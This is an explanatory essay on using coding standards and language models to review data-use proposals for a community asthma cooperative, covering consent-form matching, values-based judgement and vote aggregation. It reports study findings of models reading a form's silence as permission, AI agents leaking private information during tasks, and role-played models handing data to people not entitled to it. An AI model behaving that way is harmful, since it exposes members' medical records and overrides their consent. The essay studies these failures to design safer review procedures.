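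It could also send each member a short message before the count, with the predicted answer and the member's words it is based on: "You told us that no company should profit from your son's illness, so we have put you down as a no. Is that right?" If nothing a member has said bears on the proposal, the message should contain only the question. Members who don't reply should stay in the "unknown" column, because silence doesn't confirm a prediction. Whether a prediction could ever stand in for a member's consent is a separate question.

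## Checking a proposal against written permissions

Some proposals need little interpretation because written terms cover them. The asthma cooperative's consent forms list permitted uses, and its charter rules out another use. Genetic repositories have compared requests with terms like these for years, and some now do so with software that doesn't use a language model.

### Matching codes

The Data Use Ontology (DUO) is a short list of standard terms for what people may do with a dataset. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health adopted it in 2019. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) divides the terms into permissions, such as "general research use", and modifiers, which add limits or requirements to a permission. Workshop slides from CIRM (2022), California's stem-cell agency, list modifiers such as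 "non commercial use only" and "ethics approval required".

The permissions form a hierarchy. Research on one disease is a type of health research, and health research is a type of general research. The Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), a platform from the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, uses this hierarchy to compare requests with datasets. For the cooperative's pollution study, a match would work like this:

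1. Someone at the cooperative reads the consent form, which permits "health research", and tags the records with DUO's term for health or medical research.
2. The university tags its request as research on a specific disease, asthma.
3. The software moves up the hierarchy from the request. Asthma research falls under health research, which is the tag on the records, so the purpose matches.
4. The software compares the modifiers. If the records have the tag "ethics approval required", the university needs that approval.
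5. DUOS suggests a decision, and the committee makes it.

The match works in only one direction. If the form had permitted only asthma research, a request for general health research would fail.

### Agreement with committees

Australian BioCommons' *DAC management* reports that DUOS agreed with committees over 90% of the time in testing. In the main validation study, *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (Cabili, Lawson and colleagues, 2021), the software agreed with the committee every time. The study used selected datasets from the Broad Institute and expressed 118 of 123 use limitations, and all 52 research proposals, in DUO's terms. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of requests in the comparison at 51. With a sample that small, the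 true rate of agreement could be as low as 93%.

The figure of over 90% probably comes from a later pilot at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, an account by the NIH's genome institute, reports that two committees first tried the software on old requests. Two then tried it on new ones, and its decisions matched theirs 95% of the time. The account doesn't report how many requests there were, how many the committees refused, or whether the software was too strict or too lenient in the other 5%.

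All of this evidence concerns researchers' requests for genomic and similar medical data under fairly standard consent terms. None of it covers a charter, an insurer or a town's school records.

### What the codes leave out

The software applies the codes consistently, but someone has to choose them. In *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) translated 3,575 NIH use limitations by hand. They could express 93% fully in DUO's terms and another 3% partly. Of the 112 that didn't fit, 41 named an area of research, such as ageing, instead of a disease, and 40 named a loose group of disorders.

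DUO has no term for either of the asthma charter's main ideas, "research that benefits our town" and a ban on sale. The nearest modifier to the ban is "non-commercial use only", but Lawson, Cabili and colleagues report that committees have read "commercial use" differently, with some excluding companies altogether and others allowing them if the purpose wasn't commercial. The drug firm's request would fail if the cooperative coded its ban as "non-commercial use only", but it could pass if the cooperative left the ban out because no term fits.

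Even a familiar code needs checking, because its meaning can depend on which list it comes from. *Consent Codes* compares an older list of terms with DUO and shows that several of the older restrictions have no DUO equivalent. GRU appears in both lists but has a much broader meaning in DUO.

DUOS also treats omissions from a form in two opposite ways. If no permission covers a purpose, the request fails. But a missing modifier imposes no limit, so a form that permits "health research" will let a company's request for health research pass, even if the form's writers never thought about companies. A committee that sees only the match can't tell whether the members accepted companies or nobody asked them.

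In *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for Health-Data Sharing*, Pandit and Esteves propose writing each DUO term as explicit permissions, prohibitions and duties that a computer can compare. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues deliberately kept DUO simpler, arguing that more expressive rule languages make people translate their intentions into formal logic, which leads to confusion and mistakes. That seems a good reason for a small cooperative to avoid such languages too, provided it has another way to record that its permissions don't address a use.

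### GPT-4.1 and consent forms

Most communities have documents but no codes. A language model can answer questions about the documents directly. The largest test of this comes from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads unsigned consent forms from clinical trials and answers 21 questions about each.

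Sixteen of the questions concern who may receive the data and for what purpose, for example whether independent researchers may have it or whether it may be used to study any disease. The answer should be "yes" if the form allows the use, "no" if it explicitly prohibits it, and "not applicable" if it doesn't address it. The other five questions, on matters such as storage and genetic data, have only "yes" and "no" as possible answers.

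For each question, a search finds up to ten passages of about 1,500 words. GPT-4.1 receives these passages and rules written by experts, then returns an answer, the supporting text and its reasoning. The system took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for a person.

The model gave the same answer as the company's experts 81.6% of the time on 438 forms. The researchers then tested it on 488 more and revised the prompts three times during this test. Among other changes, they told the model to ignore passages only about blood and tissue samples, and later added examples of permissive and restrictive wording. Accuracy was 84.0% on the first 89 forms, 92.1% on the last 104, and 89.6% overall. An earlier preprint, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhanced GPT-4.1 to Support Clinical Trial Informed Consent Review* (2026), gave the overall figure as 89.5%. The peer-reviewed version appeared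 in *JMIR Medical Informatics* in October 2026.

The test wasn't independent, even though the paper was peer reviewed. The authors, who include the experts who marked the answers, work for Boehringer Ingelheim or Staburo, a Munich firm. For the 488 forms, the experts compared the system's answers with their own while still deciding which answers were correct, which may have raised the agreement. The final prompt also included an example from the validation forms.

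### Results by type of answer

Adding up the published counts for the 16 questions on recipients and purposes shows where the system did worse.

| What the form contains | Number of answers | System was right |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 4,849 | 94% |
| Nothing either way | 2,754 | 81% |
| Prohibition | 205 | 82% |

Some questions were much harder than others, such as whether the data could be used to learn about any medicine, not just the one in the trial. The system recognised 272 of the 282 forms that permitted this, but only 88 of the 192 that didn't address it and 4 of the 14 that prohibited it. Revising the prompts didn't clearly help, since accuracy on this question was 80% on the first batch of forms and 60% on the last.

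Another question was whether the form had any other restriction on reuse. The system detected such restrictions in 10 of the 108 forms that had them, or 9.3%. Its accuracy on this question was 71%, while a program that always answered "no other restrictions" would have scored 78%. Amugongo and colleagues point out that restrictions have no standard wording and that human reviewers also find them hard to spot.

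The search may have missed some of these passages, but that probably doesn't explain most of the errors. A 15-page form might have 7,500 words, which could all fit in ten passages. More likely, the restriction was in the prompt, but the model didn't identify it as a restriction.

The system answered all 21 questions correctly on 186 of the 488 forms (38%). If its errors were scattered at random, that share would be about 10%, so the errors were concentrated in certain forms. The system got everything right on all 10 Norwegian forms and 32 of 39 Polish ones, but on only 6 of 51 Korean forms and 1 of 15 Japanese ones. A community should therefore test a system on its own documents, in its own language.

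GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models might well do better. No one seems to have repeated the test with one.

### Silence read as permission

The system gave 1,071 wrong answers on the 488 forms. In 524 of them (48.9%), the system answered "yes" or "no" although the form didn't address the question. Each time it cited real text from the form, and the experts found that certain recurring phrases had led to these errors. A genuine quotation therefore doesn't prove that the form permits the use.

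Amugongo and colleagues group the errors by the correct answer, not by the answer the system gave, so some of the 524 may have been harmless refusals. In the worst case, the system answered "yes" in all 524 cases and in the 37 where it missed a prohibition on the same 16 questions. About 11% of its "yes" answers to those questions would then have had no basis. For the question about any medicine, the figure would be 30%.

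A wrong "yes" is more dangerous than a wrong "no" because nobody has a reason to report it. If the cooperative wrongly refuses a researcher's request, the researcher can complain and the committee can look again. A company that receives data by mistake won't complain, and the members may never find out. If they do, the company may already have copied the records or trained a model on them.

A charter is also least likely to address a use that is new. The people who wrote the asthma charter may never have heard of training a diagnostic model, so they had no reason to permit or forbid it. A language model that handles familiar requests well could still fail on new ones, which are where a committee most needs help.

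A system can have high average accuracy and still mistake prohibitions for permissions, because prohibitions are so rare. If a system had recognised every permission and every silence in the 16 questions but read all 205 prohibitions as permissions, its accuracy would have been 97%. A test therefore needs a separate error rate for each type of answer.

Treating every silence as a refusal would avoid these wrongful approvals, but Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues argue that overly strict limits on access waste data and keep people from benefiting from science. Many members of the asthma cooperative presumably joined because they wanted researchers to use their records.

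Some consent forms allow reuse "strictly for the purposes described" or use similar wording. Boehringer Ingelheim's experts took this to mean that anything the form doesn't mention is forbidden, so they had the system look for such phrases and change every "not applicable" to "no" when it found one. The GovLab's sample contract clause would have the same effect.

In other cases, an administrator chooses the rule. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues report that the NIH let institutions mark the summary results of existing genetic studies as sensitive. If an institution didn't reply in time, the NIH shared the results openly. Summary results reveal much less than individual records, so the risk was probably small, but the rule treated a missed deadline as permission. If a community wants a default, its members should choose it before a proposal arrives.

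### A procedure with four answers

"Yes" and "no" are not enough for this task because some permissions are conditional, and an answer of "not applicable" can leave out the condition. Some Egyptian consent forms, for example, bar other research uses without "prior referral" to a national ethics committee. For several questions, the preprint's prompts instructed GPT-4.1 to answer "not applicable" when a form contained this clause. A data committee would want to know about the referral requirement so it can tell the applicant what to do next.

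A community could instead ask for one of four answers about each part of a proposal.

| Answer | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | A clause names the use, or a category that plainly includes it, and the proposal meets any conditions | A person checks the clause |
| Prohibited | A clause rules out the use, or requires something that the proposal lacks | The committee refuses, or the applicant changes the proposal |
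| Silent | No clause covers the use | People decide |
| Conflicting | Clauses that are both in force lead to different answers | People decide, with both clauses in front of them |

An amendment that replaces an older clause isn't a conflict, so the model needs the date and status of each document.

The procedure has six steps:

1. A person reads the documents and lists every restriction, including any rule about silence. This has to happen again only when the documents change.
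2. The committee splits the proposal into purpose, recipient, data, duration and onward sharing. It adds a part for any listed restriction that these don't cover, and treats each purpose separately if there are several.
3. The model receives the full documents and gives one of the four answers for each part, quoting the clause it relied on. For "silent", it states that it found no clause.
4. Ordinary software confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the documents. If one doesn't, that part goes to a person.
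5. For each "permitted", a person reads the clause and decides whether it covers the use before seeing the model's answer.
6. The committee combines the parts. One confirmed prohibition is enough to refuse. Any silence or conflict goes to people, and only a proposal with every part permitted can go forward for approval.

A person first lists the terms in the documents because GPT-4.1 did so badly when asked whether a form had any other restriction. Someone can read a charter and two consent forms in an afternoon. The model then only has to compare the proposal with that list, which should be easier, although Amugongo and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

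The fifth step matters because a model that misreads silence as permission will answer "permitted", and people who review only the "silent" answers would miss the mistake. Amugongo and colleagues let users correct their system's output but didn't measure how often users caught its mistakes, and they warn that people may rely on it too much. Reading the clause before seeing the model's answer should help, because reviewers have to form their own view first.

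A proposed use may still be a bad idea even if every part of it is permitted, as the Havasupai schizophrenia study showed. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues would still have people review requests that could harm a community, requests that codes can't express, and requests from applicants who aren't backed by an institution.

If a community wants to automate any approvals, it could start with the requests that leave the least room for misreading. The DUOS developers plan to begin with datasets open to general research and move gradually to more restricted ones. The asthma cooperative might begin with a university's request to renew, on the same terms, a study that the committee has already approved.

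### The insurer's proposal

Suppose the insurer that wants to buy the asthma cooperative's records also asks to keep them for ten years and share them with a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

The cooperative has two versions of its consent form. The older one permits "asthma research" and, in this example, promises that "insurers will not see your records". The newer one permits "health research, including by companies". Both cover medical records.

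The committee's list of restrictions includes the charter's ban on selling data. Payment isn't one of the five standard parts, so the committee adds it as a sixth.

| Part | What the insurer wants | Answer | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To build a model for setting premiums | Silent | None, because "health research" doesn't plainly include pricing insurance |
| Recipient | Access for an insurer | Conflicting | "Insurers will not see your records" (older form) and "including by companies" (newer form) |
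| Data | Medical records | Permitted | "Medical records" (both forms) |
| Duration | Ten years | Silent | None |
| Onward sharing | Copies for a reinsurer | Silent | None |
| Payment | To pay a fee for the records | Prohibited | The charter's ban on the sale of data |

The ban on sale is enough to refuse the proposal. Separate answers also keep a mistake in another row from overturning that refusal. A model might well misread "health research, including by companies" as permission to set premiums, since the insurer is a company and the records are about health, but the payment row would still rule out the sale. If asked only for an overall verdict, the model might have given a conditional approval, as Gemini sometimes did in the test on company data.

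The committee should keep the whole table, because the insurer may come back with a new offer. If it asks for the records free of charge, the charter's ban no longer applies, but the promise in the older form still excludes the records of everyone who signed that version. For the other members, the documents don't settle whether setting premiums is an acceptable purpose, how long the insurer may keep the records or who else may see them. People should decide those questions. The first matters because some members might end up paying more for insurance.

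The payment row for the drug firm's free licence would be marked "silent", since the charter doesn't define a sale. The purpose row isn't much clearer, because "research that benefits our town" describes what the founders valued without naming any particular use.

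## Judging a proposal when the documents state only values

The asthma cooperative's charter favours "research that benefits our town", but somebody has to interpret that phrase before applying it to the drug firm's offer, for example by deciding whether a benefit to the clinic's patients counts if the firm gains far more. The committee then has to weigh the benefit against members' privacy, and the charter doesn't rank the two. It also needs facts that the firm's proposal may not contain, such as the accuracy of the free diagnostic model, which would be little use if it missed half of all asthma cases.

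A model limited to the four answers in the previous section should mark this part of the proposal "silent" and leave it to people. If someone asks for a verdict anyway, the model will fill the gap with assumptions from its training, and its reasons can still cite the charter. It could produce either of these:

- "The clinic would get a free diagnostic model, so this is research that benefits our town. Approve."
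- "The firm would keep nearly all the profit, so this is not research that benefits our town. Refuse."

Both quote the charter correctly, so software that checks quotations would pass both. They differ on whether a benefit counts when a company takes the larger share, and the answer isn't in the charter or the proposal. The committee could have the model sort its reasons into those from the documents, those from the proposal and those from neither. The last list won't always be complete, but anything on it is a choice for people to make. Swapping in a different charter, a test described later, can show whether the charter affected the verdict.

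### Values from training

A model's assumptions may resemble its developers' more than the public's. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked models to pick the five most important of 12 values for AI systems, then compared the answers with an earlier survey of the American public and of people who work on AI. The eight most consistent models chose the same five values as the AI workers: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. They left out performance, meaning how well a system works, which the public ranked second.

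The cooperative could ask a model about its values before relying on it, but the answers may not predict the model's decisions. Yamani and colleagues also gave the eight models lists of requirements for four products, including a glucose monitor and a system for predicting credit card defaults. Each requirement stood for a value, and the models ranked them by priority. Fairness had been among the top five values in 99% of runs, but the models gave it lower priority when they ranked requirements. Performance came first or second for three of the four products.

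The researchers compared these priorities with the models' earlier ratings of the same values for each type of product. Of 192 pairs of ranks, 151 (79%) were within two places of each other, but two random rankings of six values would be that close 67% of the time. The ranks were identical 18% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. Ties in the ratings make this comparison rough.

Some of the difference may be sensible. An engineer can care most about fairness and still start with the part that makes a glucose monitor work. The requirements were also synthetic, and the models are all from 2024. Even so, a model's verdicts on sample cases seem to be a better guide to its leanings than its answers to questions about values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) takes this approach in medicine, inferring the values of 12 models from clinical decisions. It also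 has doctors choose between two recommendations in invented cases.

Another approach is to ask several models the same question several times. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* does this with ethics cases that have no agreed right answer, and measures how often different models give the same answer and how often each model repeats its own answer. If the models disagree about the drug firm, the charter probably leaves the question open. Agreement doesn't necessarily mean the charter settles it, because the models may have learned the same assumptions.

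### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which *IDP-Bench* (2026) dates to 2004, offers a more structured way to judge a proposal. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. Five things determine whether it fits: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the conditions of transfer. These conditions, called the transmission principle, include terms such as "in confidence" or "with the person's consent".

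Changing one or two of the five factors can change whether a data use is appropriate. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a festival photographer who has a picture of someone in traditional dress, from which a viewer could infer the person's culture. It is appropriate for the photographer to give the picture to an archivist who documents public events, but not to give it without the person's knowledge to an employer who is screening job applicants.

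The cooperative can compare the drug firm's offer with the pollution study, which the charter permits.

| Parameter | Pollution study | Drug firm's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The cooperative | The cooperative |
| Recipient | A university | A company |
| Subject | Members | Members |
| Type of information | Asthma attacks, by street | Medical records, perhaps in full |
| Conditions of transfer | The university publishes the results | The firm trains a commercial product, and the clinic gets a free licence for three years |

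The sender and subject are the same, so the committee can focus on the other three rows and ask whether a company may receive the records at all, whether this company needs complete records, and whether the licence makes the transfer acceptable. These questions are easier to put to members than "Does this benefit our town?"

Contextual integrity doesn't answer them, though, because it depends on norms that already exist. Most patients know what to expect when a doctor writes to a hospital, but few will have settled expectations about a cooperative that lets a drug firm train a model. The theory is also about the flow of information, so it fits some objections badly. For example, the three members who want a share of the firm's profit may not mind who sees their records.

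### Tests of privacy norms

Researchers have mostly used contextual integrity to test whether models keep information private. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that in ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark, models often revealed information that the context forbade sharing. PrivacyLens, from 2024, also tested models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *IDP-Bench* reports that in PrivacyLens, leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions and often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question.

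In one such test, from *Capable but Careless* (2026), the agent has to turn someone's to-do list into a quick update. The update should include a meeting with Claire on Saturday at 11 and leave out a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a biopsy.

Current models still fail many of these tests. *AgentCIScope* (2026) ran agents on 936 tasks, and some of the best results were as follows.

| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in repeated runs |
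|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |

The same model leaked more in one agent program than in another, so a cooperative would have to test the whole system it planned to use. Longer documents may also increase the risk of leaks. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office tasks, GPT-5 passed on more of both the information it should share and the information it shouldn't when given longer material.

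These leak rates probably overstate how often a model would misjudge a written proposal, because an agent can leak information even if it would have recognised the problem when asked. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Its internal activity clearly distinguished appropriate from inappropriate sharing, but it still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios.

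In another respect the tests are too easy, because almost everyone would leave the biopsy out of the update, while the asthma patients disagree about the drug firm. A model could learn every widely shared privacy norm and still have no basis for choosing between the patients' views.

The source of the "right" answers matters too. Some benchmarks take them from law. *Privacy Conductor* lists GoldCoin, which builds cases from the American health privacy law HIPAA, and PrivaCI-Bench, which uses court decisions. Other benchmarks survey the public. *Position* (2025) objects that laws and survey preferences are only proxies for a setting's norms, and that surveys should be a starting point for further investigation. The cooperative's one-line survey is also only a proxy for its norms.

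The cooperative also shouldn't let an applicant negotiate directly with a model that can release records, because the conversation may lead the model to release them to someone who isn't entitled to them. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play two people, one of whom held private information that the other wanted. The models holding the information gave it to people who were entitled to it, but also to people who weren't.

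### Trials in research ethics

Research-ethics boards regularly apply broad principles such as justice and respect for persons to particular studies. *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) cites studies showing that boards vary widely in how they interpret the same regulations and make value judgements. A model that matched one board's decisions might therefore disagree with another's.

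Some tests of language models involve only written standards. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* used 32 set questions to check the information sheets in six clinical trial applications against British rules, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of three systems. This task is closer to reading a consent form than to interpreting a stated value such as "benefits our town".

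Trials on whole cases require more judgement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an early study in which four models each found several ethical problems in all seven cases but also missed important ones. The models generally corrected these omissions when asked specific follow-up questions, such as how to design the consent form. But a committee can ask such a question only if it already suspects the problem.

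The developer of *EthicAlly*, the prototype assistant for social scientists, had ChatGPT-4o write 25 research proposals, each with a particular ethical problem. Some problems, including scientific racism and attempts at conversion therapy, were well hidden. The assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, found the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals.

A surgeon proposed interviewing patients on his own ward and promised that taking part was voluntary and would not affect their care. The assistant still gave the proposal the highest risk score, because patients who depend on a doctor may not feel free to refuse him. The assistant could also adapt a principle to unusual circumstances. For a study of undocumented migrants, it accepted spoken consent because carrying a signed form could put them in danger.

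The score of 24 is less impressive than it sounds, because every proposal contained a problem and an assistant that objected to everything would have scored 25. For the same reason, the trial couldn't measure false alarms. The assistant also listed six concerns about the surgeon's study, and a long list is more likely to include the intended one.

The one case the assistant missed is the one most like the drug firm's offer. A proposal offered homeless people incentives to join the labour market. The developer considered this pressure to conform to society's idea of a normal life, while the assistant at first judged it harmless. The developer accepts that many human reviewers would have agreed with the assistant. The two answers differed because they came from different values, not because a fact or rule was missing. The assistant was working from general codes of research ethics rather than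 the stated values of homeless people.

### Votes in online organisations

A much larger test used real decisions from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is an online group that makes decisions by vote, and people who hold more of its digital tokens usually get more votes. Many DAOs run financial services such as lending. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent on GPT-4o-mini and had it vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight of these DAOs. They instructed it to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, a goal about as vague as benefiting a town.

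The agent's choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average regular voter. The agent could see the votes cast so far and the continuing discussion, but without either it still matched the result 91.7% of the time.

The more useful comparison is with a program that always votes for change, because most proposals pass. Capponi and colleagues don't give the pass rate, but they divide the votes into "change = yes" and "change = no". If that label describes the result, about 87% of the votes with two main options went in favour of change, so the program would have matched about 87% of them. The agent matched about 94%. It would then have matched 99% of the approvals but only 64% of the rejections. However, a note in the paper suggests that the label may describe what the proposal asked for, in which case the pass rate is unknown.

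The result for close votes doesn't depend on the label. The agent matched the outcome on 54% of the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power. On the 118 of these with two main options, it matched 58%, which is not clearly better than chance. The cooperative's members were also divided over the drug firm, so the 54% is a better guide than the 92.5% to how a model might do there.

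In the close votes, the agent agreed on average with 67% of individual voters but with only 45% of the voting power. Its score would therefore have been different if each person had one vote, as in most cooperatives. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one might predict close votes better. But an instruction to maximise growth doesn't cover what the voters disagree about, such as how much risk to accept.

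### Three past decisions

The agent in *DAO-AI* also looked up similar past proposals. Past decisions can show what a community means by a vague phrase, provided the record includes the reasons. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that ethics boards often have no searchable record of their past decisions, which adds to their inconsistency. They propose a model that can retrieve a board's earlier decisions and discussions.

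Suppose the asthma cooperative's 40 decisions include these three.

| Request | Decision | Recorded reason | What it adds to "benefits our town" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university in another city wanted to study how patients use inhalers | Approved | "Our clinic can use the findings" | The researchers can come from elsewhere |
| An inhaler manufacturer wanted readings to plan its advertising, and offered to pay for a playground | Refused | "The playground has nothing to do with the research" | The benefit must come from the research itself |
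| A software company wanted to test an app that warns of asthma attacks | Approved on condition that patients could keep the app | "They can make money if our patients keep what works" | A company can profit if the benefit lasts |

With these decisions in the prompt, it is much harder for a model to argue either side of the drug firm's offer. The first shows that the firm needn't be local. The second doesn't count against the free licence, because the licence, unlike the playground, comes from the research. The third suggests that the firm is allowed to profit, but not that the clinic's benefit can end after three years. A reasonable verdict would be "approve if the licence is permanent", which is also what members wanted after their two meetings.

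None of the three decisions defines a sale, so they don't settle whether a free licence in return for data is one, as two members think. The seven members who think no company should profit from illness may say the committee was wrong about the app.

Precedents may not cover a new kind of use at all. Suppose an AI company wants to use the records to create and publish records of 100,000 artificial patients who resemble the members. No company would pay for the members' data, and researchers everywhere might learn something about asthma. In each earlier case, the committee knew who would receive the data and could set conditions. Once the artificial records were public, anyone could use them, including the insurer, and the cooperative couldn't impose conditions.

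A model could still approve the request by comparing the AI company to the university, since both would produce knowledge that the clinic could use, or refuse it by comparing the company to the inhaler manufacturer. The earlier finding that some models copy a nearby example in the prompt makes this a real danger. The committee could have the model list how the new request differs from each precedent before giving a verdict. If a difference concerns something that no earlier decision considered, such as unknown recipients, the model should answer "silent".

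Precedents also preserve old mistakes. *EthicAlly*'s developer warns that a system trained on the decisions of a biased ethics committee could reproduce the bias, and including such decisions in a prompt could have the same effect. If the cooperative's committee had always trusted universities and distrusted small companies, the model would probably treat that habit as one of the community's values. Members could reduce this risk by reviewing the precedents each year and marking any they no longer accept. They could also write more specific principles together.

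People could instead decide first and then use a model to check for inconsistencies, which is less risky. *Chat-IRB?*, an interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, suggests that the model could prompt a board to reconsider or justify a decision that departs from precedent. If the committee approved the drug firm's three-year licence, the model could flag that patients had been allowed to keep the app. The committee might then change its mind or explain why a diagnostic model is different.

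Neither arrangement seems to have been tested on data-use proposals. *DAO-AI* doesn't provide such a test, because Capponi and colleagues didn't compare the agent's results with and without past proposals. The cooperative could run a small trial by hiding the outcome of each of its 40 decisions in turn and having a model predict it, once with the other 39 in the prompt and once with only the charter. The predictions for refusals and conditional approvals would matter most.

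## Deciding what counts as the community's view when members disagree

Even if a model, or a digital representative for each person, could predict every member's answer perfectly, the asthma cooperative would still need a rule for turning divided answers into one verdict. Different rules can give different verdicts from the same answers, and the answers don't show which rule is fair. A model can quickly apply any rule, but only the members can choose one, because the choice is a value judgement about how much a minority's objection should count.

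### Two proposals and four rules

Suppose the cooperative has the staff to support only one of two studies this year. Proposal X would link patients' records to absences from school and work, and proposal Y would use only inhaler readings. The cooperative asks 100 members about each proposal, and everyone answers yes or no. Of these members, 70 are adults with asthma (group A) and 30 are parents of children with asthma (group B).

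| Supporters | Group A (70) | Group B (30) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal X | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Proposal Y | 42 | 18 | 60 |

X and Y both have majority support, and X has more supporters. But four in five parents oppose X, while 60% of each group supports Y.

Polis, an open-source website where people vote on each other's short statements, has a measure for such cases. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, call it group-aware consensus. It starts by estimating how likely a member of each group is to agree:

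estimated agreement = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

The added numbers make the estimate one half for a group in which nobody has voted. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

- Proposal X: 57/72 × 7/32 = 0.17
- Proposal Y: 43/72 × 19/32 = 0.35

Y now scores twice as high as X, although two fewer members support it. The cooperative could also give the parents a veto, since their children's school records are at stake, or report the votes and leave the decision to people.

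| Rule | Result | What it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Majority support | X | Every member's vote counts equally |
| Group-aware consensus | Y | Support in every group |
| Veto by a majority of the parents | Y, because 24 of 30 parents block X | Protection for those most affected |
| Veto by any one parent | Neither | Protection for each affected person |
| Report of the whole distribution | No verdict | A decision by people who can see who disagrees |

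Each rule has a drawback. Under group-aware consensus, one more supporter among the parents would raise X's score about eight times as much as one more in group A, which some members will reasonably call unfair.

Members should choose the rule for settling disagreements before they know which proposal it favours. Voting on that rule also requires a rule, but the cooperative can use the one it already has for amending its charter.

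### Constitutions built on group-aware consensus

Two projects have used the Polis measure to write instructions for language models. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with the highest group-aware scores into a constitution, or list of principles, and trained a model on it. They trained a second model the same way on a constitution from the AI company Anthropic.

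The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure how closely it followed its principles, as *C3AI* (2025) also points out. They left the model to settle conflicts between principles and wrote that such choices need much more human input. This is a serious problem for a data committee, because nearly every proposal requires weighing some benefit against privacy.

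A statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to be included. Because the votes had formed two opinion groups, this meant roughly 85% agreement in each, and both X and Y would have failed. The researchers chose this cut-off to make the training more likely to work, since it gave the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's had.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to describe this process as a kind of majority rule, because a statement with X's 62% majority would have failed. But the process doesn't protect every minority either. Suppose 88 of the 100 members agree that companies may profit from the cooperative's research, and 12 object. The statement passes with a score of 0.74 if eight of the objectors are in group A and four are in group B, but it fails with a score of 0.59 if all 12 are in group B.

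Polis would not sort members by whether they are parents. It finds groups in the votes themselves:

1. It records each person's votes on all the statements and fills in missing votes with the average for that statement.
2. It reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the map into between two and five groups, using whichever number separates people best.

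Whether the 12 objectors can stop the statement therefore depends on how they vote on other statements. Polis also leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, so a member who came only to object to the drug firm wouldn't count. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that the technique behind the map was not designed for agree-or-disagree data, and questions whether this way of grouping people suits a deliberation.

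The score also depends on the number of groups. A proposal with 60% support in every group scores about 0.36 if there are two groups and 0.08 if there are five, so a community can't use the same cut-off for votes with different numbers of groups.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on that experiment, later built a version for smaller communities called *Community Models*. Members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and the software keeps only those with high support in every group. These principles form a constitution, which the model applies without any training by drafting, checking and revising its answers, much as in *Reflect*.

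CIP describes trials in which three groups each completed a constitution. The groups were journalists in Sri Lanka, digital influencers in Nigeria and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners wanted the model to send people to a lawyer before a parole officer, a need that CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed. CIP doesn't report testing whether the models followed the constitutions.

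Few people went on using the chatbots. CIP's explanation is that anyone can prompt a personal chatbot to get what they want, and it concludes that shared rules matter more where no individual controls the outcome, as in a hospital's triage system. No individual controls decisions about a cooperative's pooled records either, so the low use of the chatbots is weak evidence against the method here. A more worrying finding for a data committee is that people agreed easily on principles such as "be fair" but struggled to define what a model should do differently as a result. Members may learn more about their differences by voting on sample proposals than by voting on principles.

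### Vetoes

Mushkani (2025), in *Prompt Commons*, tested a form of veto on questions of city planning. Community organisations in Montreal, including groups for disabled people, immigrants and older residents, wrote 443 prompts about their values and the city. Paraphrasing and other additions raised the total to 3,317. Mushkani compared a prompt by a single author with three ways of running a shared collection:

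- In the open collection, anyone with an account could contribute.
- In the curated collection, maintainers applied quotas for different groups and topics.
- The veto-enabled collection was also curated, but organisations representing minorities could flag harmful output. A flag took the prompt out of use until a review, and there was a right of appeal.

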